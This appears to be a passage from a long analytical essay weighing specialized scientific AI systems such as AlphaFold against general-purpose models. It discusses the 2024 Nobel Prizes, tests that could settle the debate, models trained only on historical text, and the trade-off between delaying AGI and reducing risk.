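| Evo 2 | DNA from every major branch of life | Judging and writing DNA sequences | Very low | Train the same network on one group of species |
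| C2S-Scale | General text, then data on cells | Many questions about cells | Very low | Train the same network without general text |
| AlphaEvolve | General text and code | Any problem with an automatic score | Medium: it tries thousands of programs unaided, but people set the goal and the score | Replace Gemini with an expert and optimization software |
| Claude Science | General text and code, plus the data behind its specialized tools | Most research that people do on a computer | Fairly high: it plans and runs long analyses, but asks before using new resources | Give an expert the same tools, time and budget |

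AlphaEvolve's training data is about as broad as Claude Science's, but AlphaEvolve does far fewer kinds of task and can change only the code people allow it to change. The breadth of a model's training therefore doesn't determine how much it is allowed to do.

The removal test has a weakness when a system needs both parts, because the result depends on what people would use in place of the removed part. Suppose 27 percent of designs bind when Claude uses the specialized models, 24 percent when an expert uses them, and 1 percent when Claude works without them. Replacing Claude with the expert lowers the rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the specialized models lowers it by 26. But a laboratory that can't hire an expert would lose all 27 points without Claude. A fair test therefore has to specify the replacement and how much it costs.

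### How each side claims these systems

Aguirre can count many of these systems as Tool AI. *Keep the Future Human* recommends composite systems, which combine AI models with ordinary software so that people can monitor how the parts work together. Under this proposal, the whole system can be highly general and capable, as long as it stays under strict human control and no single part comes close to AGI.

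AlphaEvolve fits this description fairly well, because people define the problem and can read the code it produces. Claude Science fits less well, because almost all of its generality comes from one part, Claude, which keeps becoming more capable. It does ask permission before using new resources, and scientists can trace every result to the code that produced it. But if Claude came close to AGI, Aguirre would have to reject the whole system, even though it asks permission.

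Hassabis can claim the same systems as early examples of general AI, because he expects general models to use specialized systems such as AlphaFold as tools. On this view, specialized models will remain in use for the same reason calculators have. A mathematician can do long division by hand, but a calculator is quicker and more reliable.

Both descriptions are accurate, but neither is enough to support its side's argument. Hassabis's argument requires the general part to add a great deal, and the evidence for this is weak in packing problems and still unclear in protein design. Aguirre's argument requires a composite to remain safe as its general part improves, and the success of today's composites can't show that it will. Von Wendt, whose position is the simplest, could accept AlphaGenome and Evo 2 but would have to give up AlphaEvolve and Claude Science, even though much of their work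 depends on specialized tools.

### General models that build specialized ones

General-purpose models may help science mainly by building better specialized systems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives several examples from the system's first year. AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a specialized model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. It also improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a power grid, raising the share of test problems for which the network found workable plans from 14 percent to more than 88 percent.

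Claude has done similar work. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that in just under four weeks, an internal general-purpose model made more than 30 specialized biology models run about four times as fast on average. According to Horsman, the August protein designs took about 12,500 hours on high-end graphics chips. If the speed-up applied evenly to that work, it would now take about 3,100 hours.

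A general model may be needed only while people build the tool. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule of a few lines for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. The rule assigns each job without running a language model. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the rule worked better and engineers could read and debug it.

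This arrangement could suit the critics, because a few closely supervised general models could build tools for everyone else, and a tool like AlphaFold can't turn into an agent after its release. Bengio and colleagues propose something similar, in which a general system without goals helps train the narrow ones. But the success of a specialized system would then no longer be evidence that people can do without general ones.

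So far, these general models have mostly improved specialized models that people had already designed and trained. They have not produced an equivalent of AlphaFold for a field that lacked one. In many fields the main obstacle would be a lack of data, which better code can't supply, though a general model might need fewer measurements or help plan them.

The critics would lose more by stopping at today's general models if stronger ones build much better tools, and there is some evidence that they do. Before the September project, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 had made seven biology models up to 2.5 times as fast, while the later average was four times. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did better with stronger language models. However, the September project may have had more time and computing power as well as a better model, and speed gains are unusually easy to measure.

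## What the 2024 Nobel Prizes show

On October 8, 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work that made modern neural networks possible. The next day it gave half of the chemistry prize to David Baker for designing new proteins, and the other half to Hassabis and Jumper for AlphaFold. Both sides can cite these awards, because the physics prize recognized general methods and the chemistry prize recognized specialized systems.

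### What the committees rewarded

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* describes Hopfield's 1982 network, which can restore a damaged picture. Each pixel is on or off, and the connection between each pair of pixels has a number called a weight. To update a pixel, the network adds up the weights of its connections to the pixels that are on. It turns the pixel on if the total is above zero and off if it isn't.

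Suppose the network stores a picture of four pixels, with the first three on and the fourth off. Pairs of pixels that match in the picture get a weight of 1, and pairs that differ get −1. Someone then gives the network a damaged copy in which only the first two pixels are on. The third pixel's weights to those two add up to 2, so it switches on. The fourth pixel's weights to the three pixels now on add up to −3, so it stays off, and the network has restored the picture.

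Hopfield, a physicist, gave every state of the network an energy, using a formula that physicists also use for magnets. Here, the energy is minus the sum of the weights between pixels that are on, so repairing the picture lowers the energy from −1 to −3.

Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and their colleagues extended this idea in the Boltzmann machine, which learns its weights from examples and assigns higher probabilities to patterns with lower energy. With the simplest settings, the repaired picture would be *e*² (about 7) times as probable as the damaged one. The machine can also generate new patterns that resemble its examples. It had little practical use at first, but in the 2000s Hinton used a simpler version to help train networks with many layers.

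The committee also credits Hinton for his 1986 work with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams on backpropagation. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, so that training can adjust the weights to reduce that error. Others had used the method before, but the three showed it could train networks to do things simpler networks couldn't.

Baker's half of the chemistry prize was for much more specialized work. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), his group's Rosetta program, from 1999, assembles short pieces of known proteins and searches for low-energy arrangements. In 2003 the group used it to design Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids whose fold was not in the Protein Data Bank. The group made the protein, and its measured structure matched the design.

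Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* reports that Baker's prize-winning work did not use machine learning. His laboratory later adopted deep learning for RoseTTAFold and RFdiffusion, but the designs the committee described date from 2003 to 2020.

The chemistry committee wrote that people could view AlphaFold 2 as "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence". It thought the network does more than recognize patterns it has seen before, because a typical protein has far more possible shapes than the archive has examples. The committee thought AlphaFold has probably learned, in effect, which distances between atoms give a protein low energy. If so, AlphaFold learned some physics from its data, but only the physics of proteins.

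### The developers' reading

In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), Hassabis said that AI might now be mature enough to "really help with scientific discovery". The chemistry prize supports that modest claim. The headline of Lazzaro's article, *Nobel win for Google DeepMind cofounder shows progress* (2024), presents the award as progress toward "AI scientists". That claim is harder to defend, since AlphaFold doesn't choose questions or design experiments.

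Hassabis also told Axios "We don't have to wait" for AGI, because AI could already revolutionize drug discovery. Critics could quote this, and also his January 2025 interview with Albergotti (2025), *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize*. There he said that AlphaFold had needed its own "bespoke architecture" and that many deep scientific problems would need the same "for a little while", until general models become fully general. He therefore agreed with the critics about which systems worked best at the time, but disagreed about how long that would last.

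He added that there "aren't many problems like the protein folding problem". That makes AlphaFold weaker evidence about other problems for either side of the debate.

Hassabis made the case for general AI in his Nobel lecture, but the success of the specialized systems he listed doesn't show that a general one would do better. His slides included systems for controlling plasma, forecasting weather, finding new materials and detecting eye disease, and at the end he called AGI "the ultimate general-purpose tool" for understanding the universe.

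Hassabis also told Albergotti that he hoped Isomorphic Labs would have its first AI-designed drug in clinical trials by the end of 2025. The company still had none in trials in November 2026. One missed date proves little, but the Academy honored Hassabis for predicting protein structures, which is a different skill from predicting how soon AI will produce medicines.

### The critics' reading

Critics can reply that neither half of the chemistry prize was for work on a general-purpose model. Baker's work even suggests that some great results don't require machine learning, let alone general AI.

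In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus thinks Hinton stands for building everything from neural networks, while Hassabis combines neural networks with explicit rules and search. Marcus calls AlphaFold's award the first Nobel Prize for this second approach, known as neurosymbolic AI.

Marcus is partly right, since ordinary programs find the related sequences that AlphaFold needs, and Hassabis also called AlphaFold 2 "a hybrid system" in his lecture. But Marcus contrasts it with "end-to-end" networks, while the chemistry committee describes it as end-to-end because one network turns the aligned sequences into atomic positions. Marcus's distinction also doesn't help critics of general AI much, because a general-purpose model that checks its proofs with Lean combines a neural network with explicit rules too.

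Hinton's warning about advanced AI at the Nobel banquet is more useful to the critics. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* prints his speech, in which he spoke of an "existential threat" from digital beings more intelligent than people. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said, warning that companies chasing short-term profits would not make safety their top priority.

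In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded that week, Hinton guessed that there was a 50 percent chance of AI becoming smarter than people in 4 to 19 years. Hopfield said he was "very unnerved by something which has no control" (Geo News' *Nobel laureate who helped create AI 'worried'* (2024)). Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years.

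These warnings are about systems that can outthink people, so they give no reason to fear AlphaFold. But they concern the dangers of general AI, and its critics also need to show that people can get the benefits without it. Hinton's view of the benefits sounds more like a developer's. His banquet speech predicted "highly intelligent and knowledgeable assistants" that would raise productivity in almost every industry, and in the University of Toronto's *In his words* he says he is convinced that AI will bring great benefits in health care.

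Hinton also proposed a different remedy from von Wendt's. In a telephone interview with the Nobel Prize website on the day of the award (*Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024), he said governments should make big companies spend much more on safety research. He did not propose that the companies build only narrow systems.

Hinton told Smith he hoped the prize would make him "more credible" when he says that language models understand what they are saying. It probably did, and his views on a technology he helped invent deserve attention. But the Academy rewarded his work on training networks, not his views about language models or extinction. BetaKit reports that Hinton thought the committee had also recognized his advocacy for AI safety. At the ceremony, the committee's chair, Ellen Moons, did call for the technology to be used safely and ethically, but neither the official citation nor the committee's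 scientific explanation mentions his advocacy.

### The physics prize and general methods

The physics prize gives developers a better argument than the chemistry prize does. Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* (2024) points out that AlphaFold relies on the kind of neural network that earned Hopfield and Hinton their prize. Language models rely on it too, and developers train both with backpropagation. The researchers who worked on backpropagation in the 1980s weren't trying to predict protein structures. A critic who admires AlphaFold should therefore accept that research on general methods can benefit fields nobody had in mind.

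However, the scientific successes on the physics committee's list come from specialized systems. Neural networks helped physicists discover the Higgs boson in 2012, map neutrinos from the Milky Way and find planets around other stars. The committee calls AlphaFold the "most spectacular" scientific breakthrough of deep learning so far. It mentions language generation only as an everyday use of neural networks.

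Some physicists complained that the honored work was not physics. The astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard wrote that the Nobel "got hit by AI hype", and Sabine Hossenfelder said the research belonged to computer science. Hinton suspected a prank when the Academy called because, he said, "I don't do physics". Others defended the choice. Matt Strassler, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, told Scientific American that the research belonged to physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience alike.

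*NERDS clarify AI's Physics Nobel* (Szell, Ma and Sinatra, 2024) refers to an earlier study of citations between papers. That study identified 3.2 million papers that were published outside physics journals but were "indistinguishable" from physics papers. Hopfield's 1982 paper was among them, as were six other papers that won physics Nobels.

This evidence supports counting Hopfield's work as physics more than it supports counting Hinton's. A post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2024) also describes Hopfield's work as probably physics and expresses more doubt about Hinton's. A physical system inspired Hinton's Boltzmann machine, but that doesn't necessarily make it part of physics. Biology inspired genetic algorithms, a search method that is hardly part of biology.

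Unlike the question of which department should get the credit, the accusation of hype matters to the argument about general AI, because a committee following fashion would not be judging independently. Hype is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Particle physicists were already using neural networks in the 1990s, long before ChatGPT, and Szell and colleagues think the work had been ready for a prize for years. But ChatGPT may well have affected the timing.

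The two prizes are not independent of each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Didn’t Deserve the Physics Nobel Prize*, nomial notes that the physics committee's best example was AlphaFold and suggests that one AI prize might have been enough that year. If AlphaFold helped persuade both committees, counting the prizes as two separate pieces of evidence partly counts AlphaFold twice.

### How far a prize is evidence

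A Nobel Prize is good evidence that experts consider a past result important. This is useful to people who can't judge protein science for themselves, and it supports the claim that specialized AI can produce at least one major scientific advance.

The prize is weaker evidence about the size of the benefits. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024) says that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2. That shows wide use, but not how much more those people discovered as a result. The announcement's phrase "enormous potential" is a forecast. The studies comparing research with and without AlphaFold came out after the prize and are better evidence of what the tool changed.

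People who already knew how well AlphaFold worked should hardly have changed their minds about general AI when it earned its developers a Nobel Prize. Given how well it worked, their chance of winning did not obviously depend on whether most future benefits will come from specialized or general systems.

Nobel Prizes also tend to come long after the work they recognize. Hopfield waited 42 years after his 1982 paper, and Baker waited 21 years after Top7. The prize for AlphaFold 2 came unusually fast, after four years. General-purpose models had made few discoveries of their own by October 2024, so the 2024 prizes would probably have gone to the same people even if those models were about to overtake specialized ones everywhere.

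In Communications of the ACM's *Nobel Prizes and AI*, Marc Rotenberg, who runs a research center on AI policy, suggests that Hassabis represents AI's promise, Hinton its peril, and Daron Acemoglu the path forward. But a different committee handled each prize, and Acemoglu shared that year's economics prize for research on how institutions affect prosperity, not for work on AI. The Atlantic's Matteo Wong, whom ABC 17 News quotes, was more cautious and took the awards as recognition of what AI had already changed rather than a prediction of utopia or dystopia.

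The history of protein research supports Wong's caution. Anfinsen won a share of the 1972 chemistry prize for his work on the link between a protein's amino acid sequence and its shape. He held that proteins fold into their lowest-energy shape, so people at the time might have expected physicists to predict those shapes by simulating the forces between atoms. By 2010 such simulations had succeeded only with small proteins. In 2016 the best predictions for the hardest proteins in CASP still averaged below 40 out of 100.

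Neural networks eventually solved most of the problem of predicting protein structure. They were out of favor in 1972, because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had described their limitations in an influential book three years earlier and funding had dried up. The 1972 committee was right that Anfinsen's result was important, but no one could have predicted from the prize which technology would make the most use of it.

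## Which observations would settle the dispute

Another prize for a specialized system or another famous proof by a general-purpose model would change few minds, because each side already expects the other's preferred systems to succeed sometimes. A test would be more useful if critics of general AI, its developers, and people who blame slow experiments for limiting progress would predict different results beforehand.

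### The same problems for both kinds of system

A contest would be the most direct test. A neutral panel could pick 20 unsolved problems from several sciences and give each to two teams with the same budget, data and quality of experts. One team would use only specialized systems and the other only general-purpose models. As in CASP, judges would compare the answers with unpublished experimental results without knowing which team produced which answer.

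Critics should expect the specialized teams to win or tie on most problems, while developers should expect the general-purpose teams to win most of them, especially where data are poor. People who blame slow experiments should expect neither team to make much progress on problems that need new measurements. If the general-purpose teams won 15 or more of the 20 problems, the result would be hard to attribute to luck, because that would happen only about 2 percent of the time if the teams were equally good.

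The choice of problems could decide the winner, since a list drawn mostly from fields with large archives would favor specialized systems. The panel could reduce this bias by picking problems at random from a longer list that both sides helped write.

The teams would also have to agree on what a general-purpose model costs. If a company spends $1 billion training a model that scientists use for 10,000 projects, each project's share is $100,000. Charging one team either the full billion or nothing would be unfair. Adding a third team that could combine both kinds of system would show what laboratories lose by giving up either. A contest that began in 2027 could produce results on its faster problems by about 2029.

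### A problem with poor data and no clear score

Developers say general systems will solve the problems that specialized ones can't. To test this, scientists could list important problems that lack at least one of Hassabis's three conditions: a vast search space, a clear objective, and enough data or a good simulator. One such problem is finding the cause of a disease that doctors recognize only by its symptoms. A general system would succeed if its explanation led to a treatment or a measurement that independent laboratories confirmed.

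Developers should expect several such successes. Critics who think specialized tools are enough should expect people using those tools to do about as well on the same list. The third group should expect models to produce explanations much faster than anyone can test them.

Physics may already have a case. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) includes a "candidate framework for quantizing gravity" among the results that AI helped produce in ten days of November. Physicists have wanted a quantum theory of gravity for decades, but the effects are far too small for current instruments, so they have almost no data on it. Medical researchers can at least run their experiments, though these are slow too. The framework would pass the test only if it predicted something new that somebody then measured, which might take decades.

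Researchers also have to count a model's wrong answers. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a language model's discoveries and mistakes both come from statements that were not in its training data but that it rates as plausible. If half of those statements are true, the model will make, on average, one mistake for every discovery. If one in ten is true, it will make nine. The proof checker Lean can reject nine bad proofs quickly. But if each explanation of a disease needs its own two-year study, and researchers can run only one study at a time, testing ten explanations would take 20 years.

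Experts might also do the hardest part themselves by turning a vague problem into one with a clear score. Solving it would then no longer show that AI can succeed without such a score, and much of the credit would belong to the experts. A confirmed success could come at any time, but the studies are slow, so a lack of successes would be weak evidence until the 2030s.

### A general model that builds the next AlphaFold

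General-purpose models have already improved specialized systems that people designed. A harder test is whether such a model can design a system as important as AlphaFold for a field that has nothing like it. People would have to define "as important" beforehand. For example, the new system might have to cut the error of the next-best method by about two thirds in a blind test, as AlphaFold did, and then increase research on the affected subjects by roughly 16 to 25 percent.

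Developers of general AI should expect a general model to build successful narrow scientific systems in several fields. Von Wendt, who wants only narrow AI, should expect human engineers to build such systems without a general model's help. Someone who thinks data are the main constraint should expect the general model to fail in any field where nobody has paid for an archive like the Protein Data Bank.

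A success would count against von Wendt's plan but not against Aguirre's, which allows some general tools. It would be much more informative if a team of experts without a language model also tried the same task with the same data. If they built an equally good system, the success would probably be due mostly to the data. A blind test could take a year or two. With AlphaFold, measuring the effect on research took about three more years, so a full answer is unlikely before the early 2030s.

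### Measuring general-purpose models as researchers measured AlphaFold

Economists could measure AlphaFold's effect by comparing proteins whose shapes it revealed with proteins about which it added little to what biologists knew. General-purpose models have no such comparison group, because they became available to almost every field at once. If they raised useful output by 20 percent everywhere, a comparison between fields would show no effect. If they raised it by 30 percent in chemistry and 20 percent in geology, the comparison would show a gain of only about 8 percent for chemistry.

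A research funder could solve much of this problem with a lottery. It could take 400 laboratories that want the best general-purpose model and give 200 of them, chosen at random, free access and training for two years. It could also help some laboratories in each group use specialized tools, which would show how much a general model adds to those tools.

The funder could measure success by counting findings that other laboratories reproduce, rather than papers, which language models make easier to write. Developers should expect a large gain in such findings in many fields, while critics should expect a small one in laboratories that already have good specialized tools. People who blame slow experiments should expect more papers and faster coding, but few extra reproduced findings.

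The main difficulty is that the losing laboratories might buy access themselves, which would make the model look less useful than it is. A lottery held in 2027 could give a first answer around 2030, because other laboratories would need time to repeat the experiments.

### Effects on patients

Hassabis thinks the best way to win people over to AI is to cure major diseases with it, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on an interview with him. Patients' health is also the fairest measure of the larger promises, because the number of papers or drug candidates could surge without changing it.

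Companies could register every new drug before its first human trial and state whether specialized AI, a general-purpose model or neither had chosen the target and designed the molecule. Researchers could then compare how often each group of drugs passed Phase 2 trials, which about a third of drugs pass now. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 33 to 50 percent would take about 130 drugs in each group, and detecting a doubling to 66 percent would take about 35. By one count, 117 AI-assisted drugs had entered trials as of July 2025, so an early answer is likely only if the effect is very large.

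Critics should expect drugs from specialized AI to do clearly better than ordinary ones, and developers should expect drugs from general models to do better still. The third group should expect research to advance faster than health improves. That group would have been right about medicine if laboratories identified ten times as many promising drug targets by 2032 but death rates were still falling at the old pace in the 2040s.

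Companies could spoil the comparison by using AI mainly on proteins already known to be involved in a disease, because drugs aimed at those proteins are more likely to succeed. Death rates also change for other reasons, such as less smoking. The Phase 2 comparison might be possible in the early 2030s. A drug that researchers begin designing in 2026 would normally reach patients between 2036 and 2041, but the deadline for Amodei's forecast is the end of 2036.

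### Could a model from 1910 discover general relativity?

Hassabis proposes a test for AGI. He and Manyika discuss training an AI system on knowledge up to 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis says that for now "the answer is clearly no". Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* gives the cutoff as 1911, and 程 describes a version in which a system that knows only the science of 1901 has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers.

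The cutoff date affects how hard the test is. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, so gravity and acceleration must be closely related. That idea was in print by 1910, although Einstein didn't turn it into a theory until 1915. A model with a cutoff of 1901 would have to think of the idea unaided.

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models couldn't have come up with general relativity. Newton's theory fitted almost everything astronomers had measured. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which they tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Einstein had no large set of puzzling data from which to learn a new pattern, so he had to guess new principles and then work out what followed from them. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly work out the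 consequences but not guess the principles.

Plentiful data may not be enough either. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Nature feature, describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. But it specialized in orbits, so the result is weak evidence about what a general-purpose model could do.

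The closest attempts at Hassabis's test have used small language models and historical text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He described experiments to it that had puzzled physicists, and gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to light quanta. It mostly failed, and imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the ideas. The elevator experiment supplies much of the guess that Zahavy thinks is beyond language models, so Hla's model was evidently also too weak to work out what follows from it.

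Other historical models have similar limits:

- TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, introduced, has a suitable cutoff for general relativity. It learned from 54 billion tokens, and papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13 percent of them.
- *GPT-1905*, a companion to Hla's model, learned from about 40 billion tokens and has never read about special relativity.
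- Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe, is larger, but its text runs to the end of 1930, so it is too late for this test. It could attempt later inventions, such as a helicopter patented in 1935.

These models learned mainly from English, whereas Einstein published in German and most of the mathematics he needed was in German, French or Italian.

It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of the training data. Old books may have modern introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Researchers often check a cutoff by measuring whether the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of later events than to those of earlier ones. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, found that models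 trained on older text show this drop whether or not their text stops at 1840. One of them had been trained on a collection that contained the history used in the test.

A shortage of text may be the biggest problem. Levine and colleagues preliminarily estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Much of that text is also full of scanning errors. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on uncorrected scans performed only 30 percent as well as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. If a model fails, it may be because language models can't make such leaps or because there was too little text from 1910 or earlier to train it on.

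Modern models can take other versions of the test. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, although a model might still recognize the answer. Uzunoglu and colleagues asked models for materials and DNA changes with particular properties, and counted only answers that matched results newer than the models' training data. This makes copying much less likely, but a new chemical formula is a far smaller discovery than general relativity.

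Passing Hassabis's test would show that a general-purpose system can invent a deep theory when someone gives it the right problem. The result would be less impressive if the model proposed 10,000 theories and the judges, who know the answer, picked the right one. The judges should make the model choose one theory itself, as Einstein did. The model could check its choice against Mercury's orbit, which general relativity explains.

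Passing the test by inventing general relativity would do little to settle the argument about benefits. The theory required a great deal of thought but very few new experiments, so inventing it wouldn't show that general AI could cure cancer quickly. Nor would a failure show that specialized tools are enough, because a model could be very bad at inventing physics and still help thousands of biologists. Before calling a system AGI, Hassabis wants to see several inventions of this kind and no obvious gaps in its other abilities.

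Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in an interview at Davos in January 2026 (Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis has since shortened this to two or three years. On that forecast, a system might be clever enough by 2029, but it would still have to learn from the text that survives from before 1911.

### The tests compared

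| Test | Critics of general AI expect | Developers expect | People who blame slow experiments expect | Main confounder | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problems, budget and experts | Specialized teams win or tie | General-purpose teams win most | Neither gets far where new measurements are needed | Choice of problems and share of training costs | About 2029 |
| Problems that fail Hassabis's conditions | People with specialized tools do as well | General models get confirmed results | Ideas pile up untested | Experts make the problem easier first | Success at any time; failure clear only in the 2030s |
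| A general model designs the next AlphaFold | People can do it without one | It happens in several fields | Missing data prevent it | Archives and human help | Early 2030s |
| Lottery for access to a general model | Little gain over specialized tools | Large gains in many fields | More papers, few more confirmed findings | Losing laboratories buy access | About 2030 |
| Effects on patients | Drugs from specialized AI do better than ordinary ones | Drugs from general models do better still | Health improves at the old pace | Companies pick easier targets | Early 2030s for Phase 2; after 2036 for most new drugs |
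| General relativity from old text | No clear prediction | A general system eventually passes | No clear prediction | Too little text, and later knowledge in it | 2029 at the earliest on Hassabis's forecast |

### Why counting successes won't work

It would be easier to wait a few years and count the major discoveries from each kind of system, but unequal funding could skew the count. Most of the money now goes to general systems. Javorsky expects investors to put $540 billion into superintelligence in 2026 alone, while AI drug companies have raised a little over $40 billion this decade. DeepMind has also broken up the AlphaFold team. If nobody has built another AlphaFold by 2030, developers may say that specialized AI has run out of suitable problems, when the reason might only be that fewer people were trying.

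If specialized systems received $10 billion and produced 5 major discoveries, while general ones received $200 billion and produced 20, general systems would be ahead four to one. But specialized systems would have produced five times as many discoveries per dollar. Comparing discoveries per dollar isn't quite fair either. Much of the spending on general AI pays for products unrelated to science, and specialized teams probably start with the easiest problems, so another $190 billion wouldn't buy them another 95 discoveries.

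The contest avoids this confusion by giving both sides the same budget. Researchers could also look at fields where funding for specialized AI has held steady. If new successes stopped there too, a lack of money couldn't be the reason.

### How much delay is worth how much safety

Even perfect results from all these tests would only inform the decision whether to build AGI, not settle it. On Bostrom's figures, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive now if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If specialized tools could prevent 60 percent of the deaths that AGI would prevent, only the other 40 percent would be due to the delay, and the threshold would fall to 0.3 points.

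Barnett and Amodei disagree about whether a year's delay would reduce the risk by that much, but that is a separate factual question that none of these tests would settle.

No drug trial could settle how much weight to give future generations, because that is a question of values. A critic who accepts that general AI would cure cancer decades sooner could therefore still want to wait. A developer could also accept that specialized tools would bring most of the benefits but still want general AI, because they don't want anyone to die waiting for the rest.
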